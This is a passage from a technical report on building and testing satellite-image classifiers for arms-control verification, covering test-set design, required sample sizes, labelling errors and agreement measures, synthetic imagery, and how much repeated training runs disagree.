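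The false alarm rate that developers report depends on which empty images, those without a launcher, they use in the test. Suppose that a classifier wrongly flags 0.05% of tiles that show only forest or fields, and 5% of tiles that show a crane or another heavy truck. Tested only on forest and fields, it has a false alarm rate of 0.05%. The same classifier has a rate of about 0.15% if 2% of the test tiles show heavy trucks, and about 2.5% if half of them do. Training benefits from plenty of trucks and cranes because the model has to learn to reject them, and Functional Map of the World includes a separate class of false detections for this reason. The test set, however, needs them in the proportion found in the area that the treaty covers. Some tiles labelled empty may also contain a launcher that nobody has noticed, which is partly a labelling problem.

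If developers have only two reasonable options for each of these five choices (sites, countries, sensors, dates and empty images), they could build 32 defensible training sets. A government that receives one finished classifier cannot tell whether classifiers trained on the other 31 sets would have flagged the same tiles. The developers can give it some idea by training a few of these alternatives, testing all the classifiers on the same images and reporting how often they disagree.

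### Keeping the test separate

A test is useful only if the model hasn't in effect seen the answers. Machine-learning researchers call it leakage when information about the test images gets into training. This usually happens because the training and test sets contain nearly identical images, and rarely because developers deliberately put the same file in both.

Suppose a data set has 20 images of each of 50 bases, and 80% of the images are randomly assigned to training and the rest to testing. A base stays out of the test set only if all 20 of its images go into training, which has a probability of 0.8^20, or about 1%. Nearly every base will therefore appear in both sets. The model can learn that a certain bend in a road goes with the label "launcher" and get the test image right without recognising the launcher. Overlapping tiles cut from one image make this problem worse, because part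 of a test tile may be in the training set pixel for pixel.

Developers can prevent this by assigning each group of images entirely to the training set or the test set. How they should group the images depends on what the government needs to know.

| How developers divide the images | What the test result describes |
|---|---|
| At random | New pictures of familiar bases |
| By base | Unfamiliar bases in familiar countries |
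| By country | Countries the model has not seen |
| By date | Pictures taken after training ended |

A classifier meant to find undeclared launchers must at least be tested on images from bases it was not trained on, because a hidden launcher will be somewhere unfamiliar. Dividing the images by date as well is closer to actual use, but leaves fewer for training. Developers can also cause leakage by using the test images to choose a model. If they try twenty versions and keep the one that does best on the test images, its score will be too high. They need a third set of images for making such choices, which is hard to spare when launchers are scarce.

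Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2021), in *WILDS*, used Functional Map of the World to measure how much accuracy a model can lose over time. They trained a model on images taken before 2013 and tested it on locations that were not in the training set. It classified about 60% of images correctly when they came from the same years as the training images, and about 53% when they came from 2016 or later. For the later images from Africa, it was right only about 32% of the time. The images showed ordinary buildings and land uses, so the figures do not predict how much accuracy a launcher classifier would lose. They do show that accuracy in one region can be far below the average, which matters because a treaty may concern only one region. The developers of a launcher classifier could measure their own drop in accuracy by training on all countries but one, testing on that one, and repeating this for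 each country.

### How many test images a claim needs

Suppose the government requires a detection rate of at least 95% and wants to be 95% confident that the classifier meets it. If the true detection rate were exactly 95%, the chance of finding every launcher in a test of n launchers would be 0.95^n. The test must be large enough to bring that chance down to 5%, so that a classifier no better than 95% would seldom get a perfect score by luck. Solving 0.95^n ≤ 0.05 gives n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.95 ≈ 58.4, so the classifier must find every launcher in a test of at least 59.

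The same calculation covers false alarms. To show with the same confidence that the false alarm rate is below 0.1%, the developers need 0.999^n ≤ 0.05, or about 3,000 empty tiles without a false alarm. Showing that it is below 0.01% takes about 30,000. If the classifier makes an error, the test needs more tiles.

| Claim, at 95% confidence | No errors | One error | Two errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection rate at least 95% | 59 launchers | 93 launchers | 124 launchers |
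| False alarm rate below 0.1% | 3,000 tiles | 4,700 tiles | 6,300 tiles |

The developers have to decide before the test begins how many errors to allow. If they test 59 launchers, see a miss and then test 34 more, a weak classifier gets two chances to pass, and the true confidence is lower than 95%.

Fifty-nine is also the minimum, and a good classifier will often fail a test that small because it allows no misses. One with a true detection rate of 98% has only a 30% chance of finding all 59 launchers (0.98^59 ≈ 0.30). Developers would do better to plan a larger test that allows a few misses. If the classifier fails and they study the missed launchers to improve it, they can't fairly test it on those launchers again and need another 59. A country with a few dozen launchers of the relevant type runs out of them almost at once.

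The calculation assumes that the results for different launchers are independent, so 59 pictures from one base cannot be treated as 59 independent results. Suppose a classifier finds every launcher at 80% of bases and none at the other 20%, perhaps because the soil there is a colour absent from its training images. If the bases are equal in size, its detection rate is 80%, far below the requirement. It would still get a perfect score in four out of five tests that used 59 pictures from one randomly chosen base, but in only about two in a million tests that used one picture from each of 59 randomly chosen bases.

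Real cases fall somewhere in between. Survey statisticians estimate how many independent observations a clustered sample is worth with the formula

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

where n is the number of pictures, m is the number from each base, and ρ measures how alike the results from one base are, from 0 (no more alike than results from different bases) to 1 (always the same). Even with ρ at only 0.1, 59 pictures of one base are worth about 9 independent ones. With ρ at 0.5 and six pictures from each base, the developers would need 207 pictures, from 35 bases, to match 59 independent ones. The formula gives only a rough guide to a test that permits no misses, and ρ is itself hard to estimate when there are few bases. Many countries have fewer than 35 missile bases. For them, developers can support a claim about the bases they tested, but not a general claim of 95%.

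Empty tiles are plentiful but can be just as repetitive. If each tile covers 100 metres by 100 metres, 3,000 of them cover 30 square kilometres, which a satellite can capture in a single image. Testing on those tiles would reveal little about how well the classifier works in snow, at harvest time or over a port full of cranes.

### What published detectors have shown

The best-known early search for missile sites dates from 2017, when Marcum and colleagues at the University of Missouri used a neural network to look for surface-to-air sites across roughly 90,000 square kilometres of southeastern China. Checking the locations the network proposed took people 42 minutes on average, compared with about 60 hours to search the images unaided. Accuracy was about 90% either way. The saving in time is impressive, but these were fixed sites with a distinctive layout, and the owner had made little effort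 to disguise them. A truck that moves at night and parks under trees would be much harder to find, and 90% accuracy would still fall short of the requirement in the launcher example.

Later work has mostly dealt with nuclear facilities. *The Applicability of Explainable Convolutional Neural Networks to Detecting Facilities* (Elliott, Shields and colleagues, 2022) describes a project at Idaho National Laboratory to classify sites from different stages of nuclear production, partly to help analysts find undeclared ones. *Deep learning applications on satellite imagery datasets* (Han and colleagues, September 2025) studies how to pick out man-made structures at nuclear sites. Han and colleagues combined images of known nuclear complexes, collected for the study, with an open dataset, and scored the model by pixel and by structure. The two scores can differ a lot, since a model that correctly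 outlines one huge reactor hall can score well by pixel despite missing ten small sheds, which lowers its structure score. The model found most of the structures of interest, with some false positives, and Han and colleagues expect it to save analysts a good deal of work. That is a reasonable claim for a tool that outlines buildings, but finding most structures at known complexes does not show that the model could find an unknown complex or tell a weapons plant from a fertiliser factory.

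*Sensing the Threat* (2026), from the American technology-policy organisation SCSP, is more confident about the technology. It describes change detection and the continuous monitoring of objects as proven functions of computer vision, and attributes American agencies' continued reliance on people to read images to slow-moving institutions. Stanford HAI, despite its doubts about weapons factories, agrees that software has long helped analysts find simple objects such as ships, aircraft and railcars. Those objects are common and look much the same everywhere, and developers have many examples of them. Bombers on an open airfield are more like these objects than hidden launchers are, so the bomber count that Morić and Korda propose has better data behind it than a search for hidden launchers would. The technology may well be mature for counting bombers, but that is little evidence that it can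 find hidden launchers.

Research on the training data is at an earlier stage. Sara Al-Sayed works on bias in such data, but the selected publications in her Union of Concerned Scientists profile include no study of a missile dataset. In June, VeSPoTec announced in *New Special Collection on Nuclear Verification in ZeFKo* (2026) that ZeFKo, the journal that carries her 2026 article, would publish a collection on nuclear verification. Its central questions include the role of AI and remote sensing.

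### What synthetic images can add

Developers can make synthetic images when they have too few real ones. Hoster and colleagues build a scene in a game engine, the software that renders video games, and use the rendered picture to guide an image-generating model, whose output looks more like a satellite photograph. They then restore details that the model has lost. Because they control the scene, they can choose the season, the resolution, how often the simulated satellite returns, and whether the state that owns the site is cheating. They built the images for a tabletop exercise in verification, where knowing the truth is very useful because the players' answers can be checked against it.

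Developers can use a game engine to make training images of one launcher in snow, at dusk and from forty angles, which should help the classifier recognize it in those conditions. But the images can't add facts about the launcher that the people who design the 3D version don't know. If they give the vehicle seven axles and the real one has eight, a thousand images will repeat the error. If every launcher image is synthetic and every empty one is real, the classifier can learn to detect computer graphics instead of launchers, and it will then miss launchers in real images. Developers therefore need synthetic images of empty scenes too.

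Images that look realistic to people may still be poor training material. *Generating Synthetic Satellite Imagery With Deep-Learning Text-to-Image Models* (2024) assesses generators that work from written descriptions, using standard measures of image quality and others adapted to satellite images. These measures compare generated pictures with real ones, so a good score does not establish that a classifier trained on the pictures will find more launchers. The American national laboratories have encountered this problem in their work for IAEA safeguards. A publication list hosted by Georgia Tech includes a large "hybrid" image dataset for safeguards research by Gastelum, Shead and Rushdi, and "But it Looks so Real!", a 2022 conference paper by Gastelum, Shead and Marshall on the challenges of training models with synthetic data.

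Developers can directly measure what synthetic images add by training one model on real images alone and another on the same real images plus synthetic ones, then testing both on real launchers from bases that appear in neither model's training images. Suppose the test has 59 launchers, and the second model finds five that the first missed and misses none that the first found. If the synthetic images made no difference, each of the five disagreements would be equally likely to favour either model, and a five-to-nothing split in either direction would still occur about 6% of the time. A small gain is therefore hard to distinguish from luck without more real launchers. Adding synthetic launchers to the test would not solve this, because a perfect score on 59 of them would show only that the classifier recognises the developers' idea of a launcher.

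## Labelling the images

Developers who render a launcher in a game engine know what the image shows, but labellers have to judge what a satellite photograph shows. Developers then use those labels both to train and to test the model. If the labellers tend to overlook launchers under netting, the model learns to overlook them too, and the test counts those misses as correct.

### From photograph to label

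Professional imagery analysts work slowly. The Federation of American Scientists' *A Guide to Satellite Imagery Analysis for the Nuclear Age* divides the job into establishing context, collecting images, analysing them and drawing conclusions. People who label training tiles often do little more than the analysis. They see a small square of ground, perhaps without earlier images of it, and have thousands more to label. In *Un-Doubling Diffusion* (2025), a study of image generators, people took an average of 3.8 seconds to label each picture. Developers could show labellers the whole base and its earlier images, but each label would cost much more.

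The quickest label is a tag for the whole tile, "launcher" or "no launcher". It suits searches of areas where there should be no launchers, but it doesn't mark the launcher's position, so the model may learn from nearby objects such as a crane. Drawing a box around each launcher makes counting easier, but it takes longer and can go wrong in more ways. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) found missing, misplaced and wrongly categorised boxes in collections of street scenes. In KITTI, a collection widely used in research on self-driving cars, most of the errors involved small objects.

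Launchers look small from orbit. At a resolution of 50 centimetres, a truck 20 metres long and 3 metres wide is 40 pixels by 6. If a labeller draws a box of the right size but places it two pixels (one metre) too far to the side, the box and the truck share only half of the area they cover together. Researchers commonly count a detection as correct if this overlap is at least half, so a model that outlined the truck perfectly would barely pass when scored against that label. The same error would hardly matter for a B-52, which is about 100 pixels across.

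The labeller also needs a sharp enough picture. According to the 1996 table that Morić and Korda reprint, detecting a vehicle takes a resolution of 1.5 metres, identifying its general type 0.6 metres and identifying it precisely 0.3 metres. At 0.5 metres a labeller can therefore recognise a heavy military truck but may not know which missile it carries. Developers can label a sharper picture taken at about the same time and copy the label to the coarser one.

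The choice of image can change many labels. *Now you see it, Now you don't* (2025) compared labels of disaster damage to buildings. Labels from two satellite views of the same building disagreed in 7.4% of 16,261 pairs. Labels from drone and satellite images disagreed at least 3.92 times as often, or in about 29% of cases. If the drone labels are better, copying them to the satellite images improves the training data, but it may also train the model to report damage that the satellite images don't show.

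### What the treaty counts

Even a perfect photograph may not be enough to label a vehicle correctly, because the treaty defines the categories. New START defined a mobile launcher as the mechanism that launches the missile together with the vehicle that carries it. A launcher without a missile still counted as a launcher, but a non-deployed one. The treaty defined training models separately, and inspectors could tell them from working launchers by differences that a satellite might not pick up. Russia could also eliminate a launcher by cutting the launching mechanism and painting the vehicle to distinguish it. Labellers given only the word "launcher" will have to guess how to treat these vehicles, and their labels will be inconsistent.

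Definitions also change from one treaty to the next. The original START treaty of 1991, in the US State Department's *Definitions Annex*, divided heavy bombers into five groups: those equipped for long-range nuclear cruise missiles, those equipped for other nuclear weapons, those equipped for non-nuclear weapons, test bombers and training bombers. It defined a bomber as any airplane of a type that had ever included one built or converted to carry bombs or air-to-surface missiles. An unarmed aircraft was therefore a bomber if another of its type had been built or converted to carry them, and a photograph of the unarmed aircraft could not show this. Under New START, a bomber no longer counted towards the limits once its owner had converted it to carry only conventional weapons.

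Labellers can record what they see, such as the number of axles or whether a missile canister is present, and developers can then apply the treaty's definition as a written rule. If the parties amend the definition, developers change the rule and need new labels only where the new rule depends on something nobody recorded.

### The B-52 fin

A treaty category can also be almost invisible from above. Between September 2015 and March 2017, the US Air Force converted 41 B-52H bombers to carry only conventional weapons. The active fleet now has 46 nuclear-capable aircraft and 30 conventional ones. *Nuclear-capable B-52H Stratofortress bombers* (Scappatura and Tanter, 2024) aims to label each of the 76 as nuclear-capable or conventional.

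The small fins that mark the nuclear-capable aircraft are reportedly disused antennas from old jamming equipment. The United States intended their absence to signal to Russia that it had converted an aircraft, but a missing fin does not prove a conversion. Korda's colleague Hans Kristensen had explained the fins on social media. He told Scappatura and Tanter that he had learned their meaning from Air Force officials and knew of no public document that stated it.

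The 30-centimetre fin is only one pixel long in the best ordinary commercial imagery, and because it is triangular it cannot fill that pixel. It would only slightly lighten or darken one pixel or a few neighbouring ones, as a stain or a shadow could. Morić and Korda suggest that sharper images could reveal the fins in good weather, particularly when the sun casts long shadows. At a resolution of 10 centimetres, a fin would be three pixels long. Anyone labelling images at 30-centimetre resolution would be guessing, so the labels have to come from other evidence.

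Scappatura and Tanter used photographs that aviation enthusiasts and official photographers had published online. They had high confidence in a label if the photograph clearly showed whether the aircraft had the fin, was taken after New START's limits took effect on 5 February 2018, had a date confirmed by the camera's data or an official source, and included a legible aircraft number. Their labels for 75 of the 76 aircraft met that standard. The photograph of the last aircraft clearly showed a fin, but they had no camera data to confirm its date, so they had low confidence in that label. Their labels initially differed in a considerable number of cases from a list that Jon Lake had compiled for a British aviation publication, and they resolved the differences in discussion with him. Careful experts had therefore disagreed at first about the same aircraft, even with evidence far better than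 a satellite image.

To use these labels for overhead images, developers must know which aircraft each image shows. The aircraft's numbers are on its nose and tail and may not be legible in satellite images. Even with correct labels, a model that cannot detect the fin may instead learn to recognise the bases where conventional B-52s are usually parked.

Russia never fully accepted the American account of the conversions. *After New START* (Scappatura and Tanter, 2026) reports that on the day the limits took effect, Russia notified the United States that it "cannot confirm" that the converted weapons could no longer be used for nuclear arms. The labels can also go out of date. A December 2024 law allows the Air Force to make the converted bombers nuclear-capable again now that New START has expired, at an estimated cost of $4.5 million for about 30 aircraft. Each label therefore needs a date,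 because a 2019 photograph of a conventional B-52 is weak evidence about the same aircraft in 2027.

### Measuring agreement between labellers

Developers usually check labels by having two people label the same images independently and seeing how often they agree. The raw share can mislead when launchers are rare, because two people who label nearly everything "empty" will agree most of the time by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

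kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two analysts label 100 tiles. They agree on 10 launchers and 80 empty tiles and disagree on the other 10, where each analyst labels as launchers five tiles that the other labels empty. Each has therefore labelled 15 tiles "launcher" and 85 "empty". If they had assigned those labels at random, they would both have said "launcher" on 0.15 × 0.15 = 2.25% of tiles and "empty" on 0.85 × 0.85 = 72.25%, so chance agreement is 74.5%. Kappa is (0.90 − 0.745) ÷ (1 − 0.745), or about 0.61, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The table shows how kappa varies when the analysts still agree on 90 of the 100 tiles.

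| Both say launcher | Both say empty | Split | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 45 | 10 | 50% | 0.80 |
| 10 | 80 | 10 | 74.5% | 0.61 |
| 0 | 90 | 10 | 90.5% | −0.05 |

In the last row, the analysts agree on 90% of the tiles but on none of the launchers. *AnimalFarm* (2026), a study of hateful images made by AI, found a similar gap in practice. Its first two labellers agreed on 96.0% of images, but Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance much as kappa does, was only 0.562. A government should therefore ask for kappa and the number of launchers on which the analysts agreed. Neither figure can reveal a launcher that both analysts missed, because kappa counts that as agreement.

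*BD Open LULC Map* (2025) provides a measurement of such shared mistakes in land-cover labelling. Two groups labelled satellite images of Dhaka and disagreed on 3.93% of the area. Experts then re-examined a tenth of the area the groups had agreed on. They confirmed more than 99% of the labels in every class except urban structures, where they confirmed 98.6%, so both groups had apparently made the same mistake in about 1.4% of the urban sample.

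The same person may also label the same image differently on different occasions. For *Small Data in Long-Term Environmental Vision* (2026), one person graded the visibility in 232 images in May 2025 and again in August, and changed 54% of the grades. The study judged everyone else's labels against that person's. Most changes were between neighbouring grades, and among the 161 images that received a visibility grade both times, 89% stayed in the same broad group, good or poor. Broad categories are more stable, but treaty negotiators may need finer ones.

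None of these studies measured how often professional analysts disagree about missile launchers. *Looks Can be Deceiving* (2026), which examined people who label and review aerial images of disaster damage, identified only three relevant earlier analyses of labellers' performance in remote sensing. Missile analysts might do better than the labellers in these studies, but launchers, unlike the buildings in Dhaka, may be deliberately hidden.

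### How label errors limit a test

Suppose analysts have marked 10,000 test tiles as empty but overlooked a launcher in 50 of them. A flawless model flags those 50 tiles, and the test counts them as false alarms, a rate of 0.5%. The developers cannot use this test to show that the model meets a requirement of 0.1%, even though its true rate is zero. A worse model that misses the same 50 launchers gets a perfect score. Labelling errors also distort the measured detection rate. If one of the 59 launchers in the smallest useful test is really a crane, a flawless model rejects the crane and fails.

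Errors on this scale are common. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021), by Northcutt and colleagues, estimated that an average of at least 3.3% of labels were wrong in the test sets of ten widely used collections. Software flagged suspicious labels and people checked them. Correcting the errors did not change how the models ranked against each other, which is reassuring for researchers comparing models. Treaty verification, however, depends on the error rate itself, and a 3.3% error in the labels would obscure whether a system meets a requirement of 0.1%.

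Developers can estimate how many launchers their labellers overlooked. In the kappa example each analyst labelled 15 tiles "launcher", and 10 of those were the same tiles. If all the flagged tiles really contain launchers, the second analyst found 10 of the first analyst's 15, or two-thirds. If the analysts miss launchers independently, the second analyst also found about two-thirds of all the launchers, so there are about 15 ÷ (2/3) = 22.5 in total. The two analysts found 20 between them, so they probably both missed two or three, and about 3% of the 80 tiles marked empty would be mislabelled. If netting hides the same launchers from both analysts, the true number is higher.

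Re-examining only the tiles where the model and the label disagree overstates the model's detection rate. Suppose the test also has 200 correctly labelled launchers, of which the model finds 180, and that it finds 30 of the 50 overlooked ones. Analysts who re-examine the disagreements will find those 30 and count them as correct detections, which raises the measured detection rate from 90% to 91%. They will not re-examine the other 20, because the model and the label both mark those tiles as empty. The true detection rate is 210 out of 250, or 84%. Developers should therefore also re-examine a random sample of the tiles that the model did not flag. In this example, they would have to check about 500 to expect to find one overlooked launcher.

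### Improving the labels

The simplest remedy is to use more labellers. If each of three people misses 10% of launchers independently, a majority vote misses 2.8%. A better rule for rare objects is to send a tile for a second look if any of the three sees a launcher, which reduces the misses to 0.1% but means checking many more cranes. *Looks Can be Deceiving* cites an earlier study in which 50 people labelled land cover in satellite images, and which found that a majority vote did better than independent expert review. Adding labellers quickly becomes expensive. *Un-Doubling Diffusion* used between three and nine people per picture, or 438,667 labels for 104,450 pictures, and still could not reach the required agreement on 9,496 of them. It also mixed in 57,822 tasks with known answers and disqualified 455 labellers who failed them. A launcher project could measure how often its labellers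 miss launchers this way, but it would have to give up some of its few known examples.

Another remedy is adjudication, in which a third person labels the tiles on which the first two labellers disagree. A third labeller did this for *AnimalFarm* and labelled 66.2% of the disputed images "hateful". If the pattern is similar for launchers, treating every disputed tile as empty would miss many real launchers. For treaty work, the adjudicator should ideally have better evidence than the first two labellers, such as a sharper image, since a third opinion on the same blurred shape may add little.

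Developers can also keep the analysts' disagreement in the training labels. If two of three analysts see a launcher, developers can train the model towards a score of 0.67 instead of 1, so that it learns which shapes are ambiguous. This takes little extra work once several people have labelled the tile, but testing still requires a definite answer. Leaving out the disputed tiles makes the test easier than real use, so developers should report results on agreed and disputed tiles separately.

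Inspections and declarations can provide the most reliable labels. If a party declares nine launchers at a base on a certain day and the labellers have found seven, they know to look for two more or ask whether two were indoors. Inspectors can confirm a vehicle's type at close range. This evidence covers only what the owner declares or lets inspectors see, and under New START both inspections and declarations stopped before the treaty ended. The evidence can also be hard to check independently. For example, Scappatura and Tanter accepted the American declarations that the B-52s in long-term storage were conventional.

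Software can look for mistakes in existing labels. *Learning to Detect Label Errors by Making Them* (2025) describes a method that deliberately adds errors to a dataset and trains a model to spot them. The method found real errors in five well-known image collections, but the artificial errors do not cover every kind that people make. Analysts still have to check what the software finds, and the software may miss a launcher that doesn't resemble anything in its training data.

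AI models can also do the labelling, cheaply and at any scale, but they don't agree reliably with each other either. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026), language models judged whether texts were safe, and pairs of them gave conflicting labels on 10–20% of samples, even when both models came from the same family. Labelling satellite images is a different task, and the rarity of launchers adds another problem. At the 1% false alarm rate considered earlier, a labelling model would wrongly mark about 100 of the 10,000 daily tiles "launcher". Analysts could check every tile with that label in an afternoon. But they would miss any launcher in a tile the model had labelled "empty", and a classifier trained on that label would learn to ignore similar launchers. People therefore have to label the test tiles independently, because a test that uses the AI model's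 labels measures how well the classifier has copied that model, including its mistakes.

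## Training the model and measuring how much repeated runs differ

Chance differences between training runs may decide how a model classifies a particular tile. This matters because a treaty dispute is likely to concern a single tile showing one place on one day.

Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025), in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, measured this kind of disagreement on medical images. They used five image collections, including chest X-rays, blood cells and breast ultrasounds, and four network designs, and trained 50 models for each of the 20 combinations. The models in each combination had the same training images and settings and differed only in the random starting values of the network's last layer. The 50 models disagreed on 1.2% of the blood-cell test images for one design and on 50% of the breast ultrasounds for another.

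This standard is strict because a single dissenting model makes an image count as contested. Two models picked at random from the same 50 disagreed on only about 0.4% of the blood cells and 11% of the ultrasounds. The blood-cell models trained on 11,959 images and classified about 99% of their test images correctly, while the ultrasound models trained on 546 images and classified between 84% and 89% correctly. A collection of launcher images would be closer in size to the ultrasound collection, so its developers should expect substantial disagreement unless launchers prove easy to recognise.

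### Where chance enters a training run

The first source of chance in training is the model's random starting parameters. Many developers instead start with a network already trained on ordinary photographs, but they still have to replace its last layer with a new, random one. The random order of the tiles then determines whether the model trains on the camouflaged launchers early or late. Many developers also use data augmentation, in which the software alters the tiles at random, for example by flipping or cropping them, so that the model doesn't depend on which way a truck is facing. Many networks also use dropout, which switches off a random part of the network at each step so that the model doesn't rely too heavily on any one part.

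Developers also have to decide when to stop training. They commonly check the model on a separate set of validation images after each pass through the training data and keep the version that scores best. In *Beyond Backscatter* (2026), researchers trained models to map floods from satellite radar images, using three random seeds for each model design. With one seed, two of the designs scored best on the validation images after a single pass, so the researchers kept nearly untrained versions. With the other seeds, the same designs scored best after 9 to 28 passes and did better on the test.

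The developers choose some settings, called hyperparameters, themselves, such as how far to move the parameters at each step. They usually try many combinations and keep the best, and this search often involves random choices too.

The last source of chance is the hardware. Computers round numbers, so the order in which they add them can change the total. On a machine that keeps seven digits, 1,000,000 + 0.4 rounds to 1,000,000, and adding another 0.4 still gives 1,000,000. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and the total then rounds to 1,000,001. Graphics processors do many additions in parallel, and the order can vary from run to run even when the developers have fixed every seed. Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, found that this variation changed the output of a single operation by 0.003% in one test.

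Summers and Dinneen showed that training greatly magnifies a difference that small. They trained a network to sort small photographs into ten categories, then trained it again after changing one starting parameter by the smallest amount the computer could store. After three passes through the data, one model was right 41% of the time and the other 31%. By the end of training, the models were almost equally accurate, at 90.0% and 90.1%. When Summers and Dinneen repeated the experiment with 100 models, each with a tiny change to a different parameter, pairs of models disagreed on 10.6% of the test images, compared with 10.7% when every source of chance varied.

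They also varied the sources of chance one at a time, with 100 runs for each, and found that starting parameters, data order, augmentation and hardware all produced about the same amount of disagreement. Keeping the first 50 of 500 training passes identical barely reduced the variation. Developers who want the same model twice therefore have to remove every source of chance, because any one that remains can cause about as much disagreement as all of them together.

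Summers and Dinneen kept the training images the same. Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, also varied the data, using two image tasks, two language tasks and one biology task. They ran 200 trainings for each source of randomness and repeated the hyperparameter search 20 times with each of three common methods. Drawing a different random sample of the data changed the scores most. Starting parameters generally caused less than half as much variance, and the hyperparameter search caused about as much as the starting parameters. Much of the effect of resampling came from the limited size of the test sets, so it partly reflects measurement error and doesn't prove that the models themselves differed more.

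### Three ways to repeat a training run

A treaty partner can check a classifier by repeating its training in several ways, each of which tests something different. One way is to run the same code on the same images with the same seeds. If the software is deterministic, meaning that it always does its arithmetic in the same order, this should produce exactly the same parameters. The machine may have to match too. *Performance Consistency of Learning Methods for Information Retrieval Tasks* (2025) describes earlier researchers who reproduced identical results by fixing the seed and the other random components, but could not reproduce them on a different machine. An exact match shows that the model came from the stated images and code and that nobody altered it afterwards, but not that it works well or that another seed would have given the same answer.

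*Learning to be Reproducible* (2026) treats fixing the seed as a narrow form of reproducibility that holds only for one experimental setup. The partner learns more by keeping the code and images but changing the seeds. If twenty new models all flag the same tile, the flag did not depend on one particular seed. But a mistake in the labels could still cause all twenty models to be wrong, because they were trained on the same labels.

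The partner can also rebuild the classifier from a written description, using its own code and perhaps its own images. Agreement between the two models is then stronger evidence because the teams are less likely to have made the same mistakes, although both could follow the same bad definition of a launcher. Disagreement is harder to interpret because it may come from a bug, different labels, a choice that nobody wrote down, or chance. To rule out chance, the partner needs to know how much the models differ when only the seed changes.

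None of these checks is much like repeating a physical measurement. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes how the INF Treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Inspectors relied on physical measurements that trained experts could check against objective standards. Repeating such a measurement gives a partner new evidence about the missile, but retraining a classifier on the same images does not.

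### How far equally accurate models can disagree

Researchers call it predictive multiplicity when equally accurate models disagree about individual cases. The simplest measure of it compares two models:

disagreement = number of tiles that the two models classify differently ÷ number of tiles

With only two categories, the models differ on a tile exactly when one is right and the other wrong. So the number of tiles they classify differently is

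errors of model A + errors of model B − 2 × errors they share

Suppose two models are each wrong on 20 of 1,000 tiles. They never disagree if they are wrong on the same 20, and they disagree on 40 if they have no errors in common. Both are 98% accurate in either case, so accuracy alone does not determine how often they disagree. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, du Pin Calmon and Ustun, 2019) gives the general limit. If the chosen model has an error rate R, and a competing model's error rate is at most ε higher, the two can disagree on at most a share 2R + ε of the cases. Here R is 2% and ε is zero, so the limit is 4%, or 40 tiles.

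According to a theoretical result cited by Lockfisch and colleagues, two independently trained models should disagree about as often as each one is wrong if their scores are well calibrated, meaning that about 70% of the tiles they score at 0.7 contain a launcher. In the example, they would disagree on about 20 tiles and share ten errors. This fits the experiment by Summers and Dinneen, whose models were wrong on about 10% of images and disagreed on 10.7%. The result is only a rough guide, but developers can easily measure the disagreement directly.

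Evaluators should measure disagreement between repeated training runs separately for launchers and empty tiles. In a test with 60 launchers and 10,000 empty tiles, models from two runs might each find 57 launchers and raise no false alarms. If they miss different launchers, they disagree on six, which is 10% of the launchers but only 0.06% of all tiles. The overall figure alone would make the models look almost identical.

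To compare more than two models, Marx and colleagues use two measures, both relative to a baseline model that developers choose. Ambiguity is the share of cases that at least one competing model classifies differently from the baseline. Discrepancy is the largest share of cases whose classification would change if developers replaced the baseline with a single competitor. In an example with 100 points and four models, each model is wrong on a different group of 25. Any two models disagree on 50 points, so the discrepancy is 50%. But at least one competitor disagrees with the baseline on every point, so the ambiguity is 100%.

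Marx and colleagues applied these measures to simple models that predict whether people will be rearrested. In one dataset, a model only 1% less accurate than the best one changed the prediction for 17% of people, and 44% of people could get a different prediction from some model within that margin. Across eight datasets, the second share ranged from 4% to 53%. These models were wrong about a third of the time, so their predictions could differ far more than those of good launcher classifiers.

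Marx and colleagues' comparison of methods is more relevant to developers who plan to retrain a few times and count the disagreements. The 44% came from searching all competing linear models. When they instead trained 1,100 models with different settings, as a developer might, they found an ambiguity of only 10%. Nobody can search all possible versions of a large neural network, so retraining one ten or even a thousand times will reveal some of the contested tiles but cannot prove that the rest are uncontested.

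### When the test cannot separate the models

Models that do equally well on the test may perform very differently on images unlike those in the test. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models with equally good results on held-out data. The developers then cannot use the test to choose among these models, although some may have learned to recognise the object and others to rely on something that happened to appear with it.

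D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of a standard network on a large collection of photographs, changing only the seeds. On the ordinary test, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same photographs, average accuracy fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's score on the ordinary test did little to predict its score on the pixelated versions. Pairs of copies disagreed on 16% of the ordinary photographs and on 51% of a separate set showing familiar objects in unusual settings.

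They found a similar pattern in a model that looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. Ten copies with different random starts varied more on photographs from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test. The new-camera set had only 287 images, against 3,712 in the standard test, but a statistical check indicated that this did not explain the difference. The results for a model that classifies skin conditions were less clear. Its accuracy varied between copies for some skin types, but chance could explain most of that variation.

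A launcher classifier faces the same difficulty whenever a new satellite starts supplying images. Two retrained copies that each found 57 of 60 test launchers could behave very differently on the new images, and the original test would not reveal the difference. Developers can check for this by running all their retrained copies on images of launchers taken in snow, at low sun angles or by an unfamiliar sensor, but this uses up more of the scarce launcher images.

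### Measuring the variation between runs

Developers can measure how much their runs vary with a fairly simple procedure:

1. Before training, they choose the test images, the number of runs and a rule for setting each model's threshold, for example to give a 0.1% false alarm rate on the validation images. Without a common rule, two models may disagree merely because one has a lower threshold.
2. They train at least twice with every seed fixed. If the resulting models differ, the hardware or software is adding chance of its own.
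3. They vary one source of chance at a time and hold the others fixed, as Summers and Dinneen did.
4. They vary everything together, including the division of images between training and testing and the search for hyperparameters.
5. They report the average and spread of the detection rate and false alarm rate, the disagreement on launcher and empty tiles, and the share of tiles on which any model dissents.

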